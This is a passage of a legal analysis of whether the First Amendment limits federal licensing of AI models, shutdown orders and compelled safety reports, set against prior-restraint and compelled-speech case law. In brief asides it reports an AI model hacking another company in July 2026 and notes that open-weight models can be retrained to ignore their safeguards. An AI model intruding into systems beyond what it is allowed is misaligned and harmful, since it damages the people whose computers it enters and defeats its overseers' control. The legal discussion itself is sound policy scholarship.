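A trial judge faced the question more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Judge Anne Conway let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The ruling doesn't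 bind other judges, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question.

None of the appeals court decisions on code dealt with a system that writes its own answers. *Junger* and *Bernstein* concerned code that people had written, so they offer little beyond the general point that code can be both functional and expressive. *Vartuli* is more useful because, under its reasoning, an answer that a user reads and thinks about would probably be speech, but a command that an AI agent sends straight to a bank's computer would not. The Third Circuit's test leads to a similar distinction, since judges there consider who receives a communication and what it conveys. A developer in that circuit would still have to identify who is speaking when a chatbot answers, or persuade the court that an answer can be speech as long as someone reads it.

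A hosted model that both chats and acts will fall on both sides of this line. The government could try to regulate only the actions, for instance by making a developer disable a model's ability to run code on other people's computers. But a release license or a shutdown order restricts the conversation along with the dangerous tool.

### Training without releasing

A company that trains a model on its own computers sends no message to anyone. In *Corley*'s terms, it is communicating with a machine, which the Second Circuit said is never protected. Under the Third Circuit's test, the company would have to identify who was receiving its ideas during training. The training license would also leave the company free to publish its methods and argue about them in public.

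The developer would reply that the First Amendment protects making speech as well as publishing it. Congress could not require a license to write a novel, even one never meant for publication. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California law on violent video games, the Supreme Court said it makes no difference whether a law regulates creating, distributing or consuming speech. The remark in *Sorrell* about creating information would also help, at least outside the Third Circuit. But this argument works only if the finished model is itself speech and not a tool for producing speech, because training such a tool is more like building a printing press.

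The First Amendment would also limit Congress's power to license printing presses. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. To defend a training license, the government would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York officials from closing an adult bookstore where prostitution was taking place. The closure also ended book sales, but the books were not the reason for it. A training license resembles the tax because it singles out the makers of one tool for speech, but it also resembles the closure because the reason for it is what the tool might do. A court would probably give the second resemblance more weight while the model has no users. *Arcara* would be even more useful in defending a shutdown order against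 a model that had already broken into someone's computers.

The release license raises the speech problem directly because it keeps answers from people who want to read them. How hard a refusal would be to defend depends partly on the danger behind it. If the Secretary refused a license because a model could break into hospital computers on its own, the government could argue under *Corley* that it was regulating a function. If the Secretary refused because the model explained too clearly how to make a deadly virus, the harm would come from a reader understanding the words. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, because whether people broke the law depended on what they said. The Court still upheld the ban, relying heavily on the government's judgment about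 national security. The government would cite that result to defend the refusal, but *Humanitarian Law Project* concerned advice given in coordination with known terrorist groups, while refusing a release license would keep a model from everyone.

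## When a license requirement is a prior restraint

If a court agrees that the First Amendment covers a model's answers, the release license looks like a prior restraint, a rule or order that forbids speech in advance. Judges distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after publication, when the words are already out and a prosecutor has to prove a case. A licensing office can block speech just by failing to answer, and the public never learns what was blocked.

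If the First Amendment applies and a court treats the model release license as a license to speak, the requirement would probably fail, mainly because it sets no deadline for a decision and makes the developer prove that the model is safe. Congress could fix both defects. The government could also argue that the license regulates what a model does, regardless of the content of its output. That argument would require fewer changes to the license requirement to succeed.

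### The presumption against prior restraints

Jay Near ran a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. Minnesota let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" paper as a nuisance, and a judge shut down Near's. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), reasoning that the guarantee of a free press exists chiefly to prevent prior restraints on publication. Anyone Near had libeled could still sue him afterward. The Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

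Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the Court refused, 6–3, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Stewart's opinion, which said he could not conclude that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only Justice White joined that opinion, so it is not the Court's own test, although Mark and Scher treat it as one. White also stressed that Congress had never authorized such an injunction. A licensing statute would supply that authority, so the government would be in a somewhat better position than it was in 1971.

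In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The judge doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the injunction.

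Officials would cite *Progressive* to defend refusing a license to a model that could guide a user through making a deadly virus, but that decision doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher, who favor licensing, concede that no clear precedent supports a prior restraint based on speculative danger, even danger to everyone alive. They also note that the judge in 1979 had hard evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Officials have more evidence about AI now than when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, because an OpenAI model hacked another company in July 2026, but one intrusion falls far short of Stewart's standard.

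A more basic problem under these cases is that the release license blocks an entire model, including its answers about cooking or tax law, before the Secretary has found anything wrong with it. The injunction in *Progressive* covered only technical details in one article, and the magazine could have printed the rest. The shutdown order is a little easier to defend, because the Secretary must first find that a particular model poses an imminent risk. But the order still cuts off future speech, as the one against Near did, and no judge has to approve it.

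### Officials with too much discretion

Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get the mayor's permission every year to put newsracks on the sidewalk, and its ordinance set no real limit on the mayor's reasons for refusing. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge the ordinance on its face. The justices worried that publishers would soften their coverage to please the mayor, and that a mayor with unbridled discretion could punish critics without leaving proof. An AI company that needs the Secretary's approval for its next model has a similar reason to prevent its current model from producing output that embarrasses the administration.

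Courts don't treat every license that touches speech this way. A mayor could abuse a building permit to punish a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but the *Lakewood* Court said the newspaper would have to wait until that happened to challenge it. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit (2024) applied that distinction to a federal law against breaking the digital locks on movies, books and software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts certain uses. A security researcher and an inventor argued that this made the Librarian a censor, and pointed to a 2015 exemption that let university students copy film clips but left out students in large online courses.

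The court disagreed because people break digital locks for many reasons unrelated to expression, such as repairing an MRI machine or an alarm clock. It therefore compared the law to an ordinary ban on trespassing. A newsrack, by contrast, always distributes speech. Anyone who thought the Librarian had refused an exemption because of a message could still bring an as-applied challenge.

A release license for AI falls somewhere between a newsrack permit and the digital-lock rule in *Green*. The government would point out that the compute threshold counts arithmetic operations and would apply equally to a model that designs proteins or drives trucks. *Green* would be its best authority for blocking a facial challenge in federal court in Washington. But developers build most of today's largest models to produce language, and denying a license for a chatbot blocks a service that people normally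 use for conversation. The developer probably has the better argument against a license to release a model, but probably not against a license to train one.

Federal arms-export rules already give officials the kind of licensing discretion that troubled the Court in *Lakewood*. The rules require a license to share technical data about weapons with a foreigner, even at a conference in the United States. The State Department may refuse a license to protect national security or foreign policy, or whenever refusal is "otherwise advisable". Its rules bar review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

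The Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) could have tested that system. A law firm wanted to use published technical data as examples in talks and free materials about complying with the rules. It feared prosecution because the department had said data counted as public only if the government had approved its release. The court held that the rules plainly exempt published information, despite the department's statement. Because the firm therefore needed no license, its case was moot, and the court never ruled on the phrase "otherwise advisable".

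A developer with an unreleased model would clearly need a license, so it wouldn't lose on that ground. It also wouldn't have to apply for one before suing, because the Second Circuit repeated the rule that a speaker may challenge excessive licensing discretion without having sought a license. But the developer should describe its model in detail. Earlier in the same suit, the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction partly because the law firm would not say what data it planned to use, which left her to assume the worst.

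Officials have the most discretion when no statute governs them. The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's warnings to book distributors were an unlawful prior restraint, even though the commission had no power to ban books. A developer could make the same argument about the federal review, but it would have to show that there was a threat behind the government's request, and a company that wants the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue.

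### Film censors and park permits

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the law gave exhibitors no quick way to get a judge's decision. Under *Freedman*, a censor must issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor has to prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film. Any ban before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, and the court must rule promptly.

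Later cases give a rough idea of what counts as short. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court gave customs officials 14 days to start a case over pictures they had seized, and gave the trial court 60 days to finish it.

The rules are less strict when officials license a business instead of a particular film. *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licenses for adult bookstores and theaters. The lead opinion still required a deadline for the licensing decision and prompt access to a court, but it let the city leave it to the applicant to sue, since an applicant with a whole business at stake had good reason to do so.

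Courts relax these procedural requirements further for permits that have nothing to do with content. Chicago required a permit for any event of more than 50 people in its parks, and organizers of rallies for legal marijuana argued that the city had to follow the procedures in *Freedman*. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), because the permits kept events from conflicting and officials didn't consider what anyone planned to say. Such a law still needs adequate standards for officials and effective court review. Chicago's ordinance listed the grounds for refusal and required officials to explain their decisions and make them within 28 days.

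### A release license with a 120-day review

Suppose Congress gave the Secretary 120 days from receiving a complete application to decide whether to license a release.

This version would almost certainly fail under the Pentagon Papers case. It would keep every covered model off the market for up to four months before anyone had shown the model was dangerous. The Secretary might be able to justify refusing a particular model at the end of that time, but not making harmless models wait.

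A judge following *Lakewood* would examine how precise the licensing criteria are. "Unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" is probably precise enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but courts expect more precision from a law that licenses speech. Because the license leaves "catastrophic harm" undefined, a Secretary could decide that it covers political misinformation before an election. The definition in H.R. 9925 would rule out most such decisions.

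The license is harder to defend under *Freedman*. The review period is more than twice as long as the one the Court rejected in *Teitel*, and it starts only when the application is complete, so the Secretary could delay it by asking for another test. The license also puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't mention a court. A judge who followed *FW/PBS* might leave it to the developer to sue, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to do so. But that opinion relied partly on the fact that Dallas officials weren't judging the content of particular works, as AI officials might be.

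If the judge considered the license content-neutral and applied *Thomas*, 120 days could well survive. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes longer than checking a park calendar. Even the original license, with no deadline, might pass, though the developer would reply that court review isn't effective if the Secretary never makes a decision to review. (The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to act after unreasonable delay, but such suits take time.)

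Congress could do better under all these cases by rewriting the license like this:

- The Secretary shall decide within 30 days after a developer files an application. If the Secretary does not, the developer may release the model.
- The Secretary may object only on a written finding that the model can carry out, or substantially help someone carry out, an attack that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
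- To stop the release, the Secretary shall ask a federal court for an injunction and prove that finding. The court shall rule within 30 days.

The government would have trouble arguing that 30 days is unworkable, because the June executive order also gives officials up to 30 days with a model. The court provision probably matters most, since it makes a judge responsible for any lasting ban. It would also burden the government most, because officials would have to prove what a model can do within weeks, perhaps using classified tests.

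Even this version would not entitle the Secretary to block protected speech. Maryland's censors were looking mainly for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and *Freedman*'s procedures were meant to keep them from banning protected films by mistake. Similar procedures here would bring the government's evidence before a judge promptly, but the judge would still have to decide whether the danger justified the ban.

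Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would involve a court from the start. It would let a judge in Washington, D.C., halt a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This is much closer to *Freedman* than the Senate plan that Rozen reported, under which the company would have to sue. But Anthropic's bill might be hard to use, because officials would struggle to show that an unreleased model posed an imminent threat.

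### The argument that a license regulates function

Government lawyers would try to avoid the presumption against prior restraints by arguing that the license requirement targets what a model can do, such as breaking into a power company's network, and affects speech only incidentally. If the judge agreed, he or she would apply only intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *O'Brien*, the draft-card case.

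The best recent support for this argument is *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld a law that gave the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, 270 days to sell it or lose the American market. TikTok had 170 million users in the United States, so a ban would have affected a great deal of speech. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's goal of keeping China from collecting users' personal data didn't depend on what they posted. It deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, without requiring proof that China had done so. The Court upheld the law even though disclosure rules or limits on data sharing might have worked, because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive option.

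All of this would help the government defend a license requirement meant to prevent hacking. Congress would be predicting harm from unreleased models, and judges would give that prediction considerable weight.

Developers would have two good replies. The first is that a developer could often get its license by changing what the model says, for instance by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents, which suggests that the license depends on content. TikTok could not escape the ban by changing what appeared on the app, and the Court thought that significant. The second is that under *Reed*, the case about church signs, a law that singles out speech by its function or purpose may also be content-based, so calling the concern "function" doesn't by itself make the license content-neutral. As under *Corley*, the government's argument is therefore stronger when the concern is hacking by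 the model itself than when it is dangerous answers.

Many models would raise both concerns. Congress also had two concerns about TikTok: that China would collect users' data and that it would secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok's lawyers argued that the second was a content-based reason that should trigger strict scrutiny. The Court didn't decide which test applies to a law with mixed reasons, because it found that Congress would have passed this one over data collection alone. An AI law would be in the same position if hearings and findings showed that Congress would have required licenses because of hacking alone.

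The comparison with TikTok is limited. The U.S. Supreme Court called its holding narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. It relied heavily on a foreign adversary's control of the company, a concern that most American AI developers could say does not apply to them. ByteDance could also have kept TikTok and its videos available by selling the app. The Court did not discuss prior restraint, so a license requirement that passed intermediate scrutiny would still need the standards and court review that *Thomas* requires.

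### Licensing people whose work is speech

The government might defend an AI license by comparing it to the licenses states require of doctors, lawyers and therapists, who do much of their work by talking. The Supreme Court came close to ruling on such licenses in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions and tried to stop him from publishing stock newsletters. The Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute to exempt newsletters that give every subscriber the same advice.

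In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), Justice White, writing for three justices, would have decided the constitutional question. He thought the government may license people who take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment for that client, but that a ban on publishing general advice should be reviewed like any other restriction on speech. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal judge in Washington used this distinction to rule for people who sold commodity trading advice through books, websites and software without registering. A chatbot doesn't fit clearly on either side of White's distinction. It tailors its answer to one person's savings or symptoms, as an adviser would, but its developer has never met that person and sells the same model to everyone.

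Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to those conversations. In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled for her 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* and told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, thought the opinion strongly hinted that the law would fail.

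Justice Gorsuch rejected Colorado's claim that it was regulating treatment. Speech doesn't become conduct because a state calls it conduct, he wrote, and a law that mostly regulates conduct still gets full First Amendment review when the government applies it to speech alone. He allowed less demanding review if the speech is integral to an unlawful act, or if the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. He also observed that licensing laws have traditionally asked whether a person is qualified, and that this doesn't let the state dictate the person's views. This tradition would give little support to an AI license, because the Secretary would be examining the product and, in part, what it says.

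*Chiles* would be most useful to the developer of a model that only answers questions and has no access to tools. The counselor in that case only talked, while many AI models also write and run code, and Colorado had allowed one point of view and banned the opposite one. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, therefore goes too far when it reads the ruling to mean that governments can no longer defend rules on AI recommendations as regulation of business conduct.

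Much would then depend on why the Secretary refused the license. A refusal because the model criticized government health advice would almost certainly be unconstitutional. A refusal because the model gave anyone who asked a method for making nerve gas would be based on the subject of the answer, not on any opinion. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that rules based on subject but not opinion raise a harder question, and that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when it saw no real risk of officials suppressing ideas. The majority repeated that content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny, so the government could not count on her approach.

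### Mark and Scher's defense of AI approval

Mark and Scher argue that licensing would be lawful as an "administrative" prior restraint, which they distinguish from "classic" ones such as the injunction the government sought against the *New York Times*. They ask for clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal, but add that a content-neutral license would need none of these safeguards. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presented the analysis as a starting point and noted that it was outside the supervising team's expertise.

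The D.C. Circuit explained in *Green* that a content-neutral permit law doesn't need *Freedman*'s full procedure but does need adequate standards and effective court review. The paper's point about content-neutral licenses is therefore mistaken. Calling a restraint administrative doesn't make it easier to defend. The D.C. Circuit noted in the same opinion that a system for licensing speech in advance bears a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and the Supreme Court described the restraint in the Pentagon Papers case the same way.

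Mark and Scher's proposal also conflicts with their own list of safeguards. They base AI approval on the systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, in which the applicant has to show that the product is safe, and the model license works the same way. But their list, following *Freedman*, puts the burden of proof on the government. Congress would have to abandon the aircraft approach or hope that a court would treat AI developers like the bookstores in *FW/PBS*.

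Their argument is stronger when they assume that strict scrutiny applies. They concede that a court might find safety tests content-based, because testers judge a language model largely by the text it produces, but they argue that a license could still survive. They rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the government didn't have to prove that the terrorist groups were planning an imminent attack. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. To keep the rule narrow, they suggest defining the dangerous information precisely and borrowing from the risk policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already use.

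The developer would answer that the Secretary could instead let it release the model with filters that block dangerous answers. This objection is strong for a hosted model, and the Secretary would need evidence that the filters don't work. It is much weaker for a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, so refusing the license may be the only measure that works. But the government is also least likely to need that argument for open weights, since weights that people merely run are probably not speech.

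## When a required report is compelled speech

A reporting rule avoids the presumption against prior restraints because it doesn't stop a developer from publishing anything. But it does make the developer speak, and the First Amendment limits that too. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. But courts rarely object to the rules that routinely make businesses file tax returns, report accidents and print ingredients on packages.

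A developer could raise a compelled-speech claim even if a court had decided that model weights aren't speech, because a written report is speech whatever it describes. The claim's chances would depend mostly on what the developer had to report. A court would probably uphold the confidential reporting requirement, since test results, training runs and incidents are mostly matters of fact. The public reporting requirement is less secure, particularly where it covers the plan for preventing catastrophic harm. A duty to tell the public how dangerous a model is would be the hardest to defend.

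### Three tests for compelled speech

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little First Amendment interest in withholding facts from customers. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the government's purpose and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. This test is close to rational-basis review, and most rules pass it.

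If *Zauderer* doesn't apply but the speech is commercial, courts use the form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted saving energy as a substantial interest but struck down the ban because it also covered advertising for efficient appliances.

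Most other compelled statements face strict scrutiny, so the level of review depends largely on whether a report counts as commercial speech. The core of that category is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, and a safety report doesn't much resemble that.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder to use. California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It held that the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have run its own advertising campaign. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no license.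 The Court held that this rule would probably fail even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown no real confusion among patients and a clinic with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

The Court added that it did not question the legality of long-accepted health warnings or of factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Government lawyers defending an AI reporting rule would quote that passage. But after *NIFLA*, challengers can now argue that even a true statement is too controversial for lenient review, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explained in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. The Ninth Circuit has not been consistent on this point. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops warn customers about carrying cell phones in their pockets. It later blocked a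 California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, largely because scientists disagreed about the risk. A required warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would face the same problem if experts disagreed about how much the model would help.

Courts also disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies outside advertising. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that it doesn't. Federal rules had required some companies to state, in a government filing and on their own websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning that minerals in them might have helped fund war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court also thought that this phrase made a company confess moral guilt. The challengers raised no First Amendment objection to reporting where their minerals came from. Since then, the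 Supreme Court has cited *Zauderer* in *Moody v. NetChoice* as the test for rules that make platforms explain why they removed a post, which isn't advertising. A developer suing in Washington, D.C., would still have a favorable precedent for challenging anything it had to post on its website.

### Reports that only officials read

Under *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a reporting requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the reports are confidential. The government therefore couldn't defend an AI reporting rule just by arguing that nobody hears the developer say anything. In *Bonta*, California required charities to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally posted nearly two thousand of them online. The Supreme Court held the requirement invalid on its face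 because donors might stop giving if they feared exposure and the state hardly ever used the lists to start investigations.

That case was about freedom of association, and the Court required a narrowly tailored rule without treating the lists as compelled speech. An AI developer's test results don't reveal who supports a cause. The case would matter more if the Secretary asked which advocacy groups a developer funded or which employees had signed a petition about AI safety. It also suggests that officials should be able to show how they use the information they collect.

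Other courts have upheld requirements to report plain facts. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected the compelled-speech claim of a lawyer who didn't want to tell the tax authorities which clients had paid him in cash. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares it held, and even to explaining why it should be exempt. The D.C. Circuit applied a test close to rational-basis review and ruled for the commission. The court did not decide whether the commission could publish the information, so the decision fits the confidential report almost exactly.

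The Ninth Circuit was much stricter in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess in writing each service children were likely to use, identify any risk of "material detriment" to them and plan how to reduce it. The attorney general could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court held that the law compelled businesses to give opinions about which content is harmful to children and made them act as censors for the state. It applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked, because California could have educated parents or encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters.

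Weeks later the same court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), on a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on their terms of service. The companies had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state published the reports. The court reasoned that a company describing its rules in the state's categories was implicitly taking a position on how to moderate that content. It again applied strict scrutiny and held that those parts of the law were probably unconstitutional. But it suggested, as Sokhansanj and Arnold noted, that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. That suggestion would help defend a rule that made AI developers publish the safety plans they already had.

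Both laws dealt with judgments about other people's speech. Requiring a developer to report whether a thief could copy its model's weights doesn't make the developer a censor, but requiring it to report whether the model gives politically extreme answers comes much closer to doing so.

### Oregon's drug price reports

A 2018 Oregon law requires drug companies to report to the state when they raise the price of a drug costing at least $100 a month by 10 percent or more in a year. The report must include the drug's current and past prices, its sales revenue and profit, the cost of making and marketing it, the highest prices paid abroad, and the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The state posts most of this on its website, apart from trade secrets. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, sued, and a federal judge struck down the whole reporting requirement, although PhRMA's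 First Amendment arguments at that stage had addressed only the requirement to list those factors.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh, writing for two of the three judges, held that the reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular products on the market. She applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. Drug buyers know much less than sellers do, and Oregon had a substantial interest in narrowing that gap. The state did not have to prove that the reports would lower prices, because it had never claimed that they would.

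PhRMA argued that a company explaining a price increase is giving an opinion. Koh answered that the factors a company considered are historical facts. Oregon had told the court that it would accept an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". The state's choice of questions also did not make companies express the state's views. Readers would know that the state chose the questions, just as shoppers know that the government requires added sugar to be listed on a cereal's nutrition label, and a drug company could use the same report to give its own account.

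Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted the questions about prices, revenue and time on the market. But he thought the questions about pricing strategy compelled companies to give opinions and reasons that no seller would ordinarily offer when proposing a sale. He would have applied strict scrutiny to those questions and struck them down. He also thought that by asking so much about costs, Oregon implied that only higher costs can justify higher prices. Finally, he argued that the majority's reasoning had no limiting principle. Koh answered that the limit was the reports' close connection to product sales.

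Koh also questioned PhRMA's position that courts should treat every report to the government as compelled speech and apply strict scrutiny unless the report is commercial. She preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reports that demand a political or ideological statement, as she thought the Eighth and D.C. Circuits had done. She relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law making professional fundraisers tell each potential donor how much of their past collections had gone to charity, but suggested that the state could collect the figures and publish them itself. Koh did not have to choose between the two approaches, because Oregon won under either one.

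The choice would matter for AI. Koh classed Oregon's reports as commercial partly because they helped buyers, but no customer would see a confidential AI report. Under PhRMA's approach, a developer could argue that such a report isn't commercial speech and must face strict scrutiny, even though it burdens the developer less than a published one would. The argument is stronger for the quarterly summaries in H.R. 9925, which cover risks from a company's internal use of its models and may not involve a sale. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled out this argument, but judges would be reluctant to accept it because it would also threaten the long-standing requirement that charities file annual returns with the tax authorities, an example Koh herself gave.

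PhRMA took the case to the Supreme Court, and in 2026 the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, for his views. They usually do this only in cases they are seriously considering. Federal agencies depend on many reporting rules of their own, so the government has good reason to oppose a broad ruling for PhRMA.

### California's climate reports

The Ninth Circuit drew the clearest recent line between facts and judgments in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026. Business groups had challenged two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, including those from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from suppliers, customers and others they don't control (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more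 than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a divided panel, treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), she compared them to product warnings and noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The reporting requirements probably passed intermediate scrutiny. California had substantial interests in informing investors and cutting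 emissions, and it could cite studies in which mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It failed to prove a third interest, preventing misleading claims, because the record didn't show that companies routinely misled anyone when they talked about climate change.

The Scope 3 reporting requirement probably failed. Judge Nguyen applied strict scrutiny because she thought third parties' emissions were too remote from a company's own business for reports about them to be commercial speech. Companies would have to collect the figures from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state could make its own estimates, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

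SB 261 probably failed as a whole. A company would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its plans. Nguyen saw this as a demand for value-laden opinions on a contested political subject. She again applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

The court decided only whether to block the laws while the suit continues. The challengers and the state could ask for a rehearing by a larger panel, and the trial judge must still rule on the laws' validity. He must also decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, WilmerHale warned, the requirements that passed review could fall too. Congress could reduce this risk in an AI law by stating that each reporting duty remains in force if a court strikes down another.

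### xAI and the training data summaries

The first major test of an AI disclosure law is still pending. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they trained on, including its sources, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information and whether any of it is synthetic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued around the time the law took effect in January 2026. (It also claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.)

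On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law for now. xAI had argued, citing a legislative analysis, that the law's real purpose was to eliminate certain kinds of bias. Bernal noted that the remarks about bias came from a supporter of the bill and that the law doesn't require developers to discuss bias. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models they might use. He seemed inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial but declined to apply *Zauderer*, since the Supreme Court has rarely used it beyond misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to tell, under intermediate scrutiny, whether California had asked for more than it needed. He added that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, as Sokhansanj and Arnold reported.

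xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the state, compared the summary to an ingredient label in its brief and urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often sides with speakers against the government, also favored relaxed review in this case, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

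The ingredient comparison works for a list of data sources, but not for every disclosure about AI. Unlike the amount of salt in a company's soup, a model's chance of causing a disaster has no agreed method of measurement.

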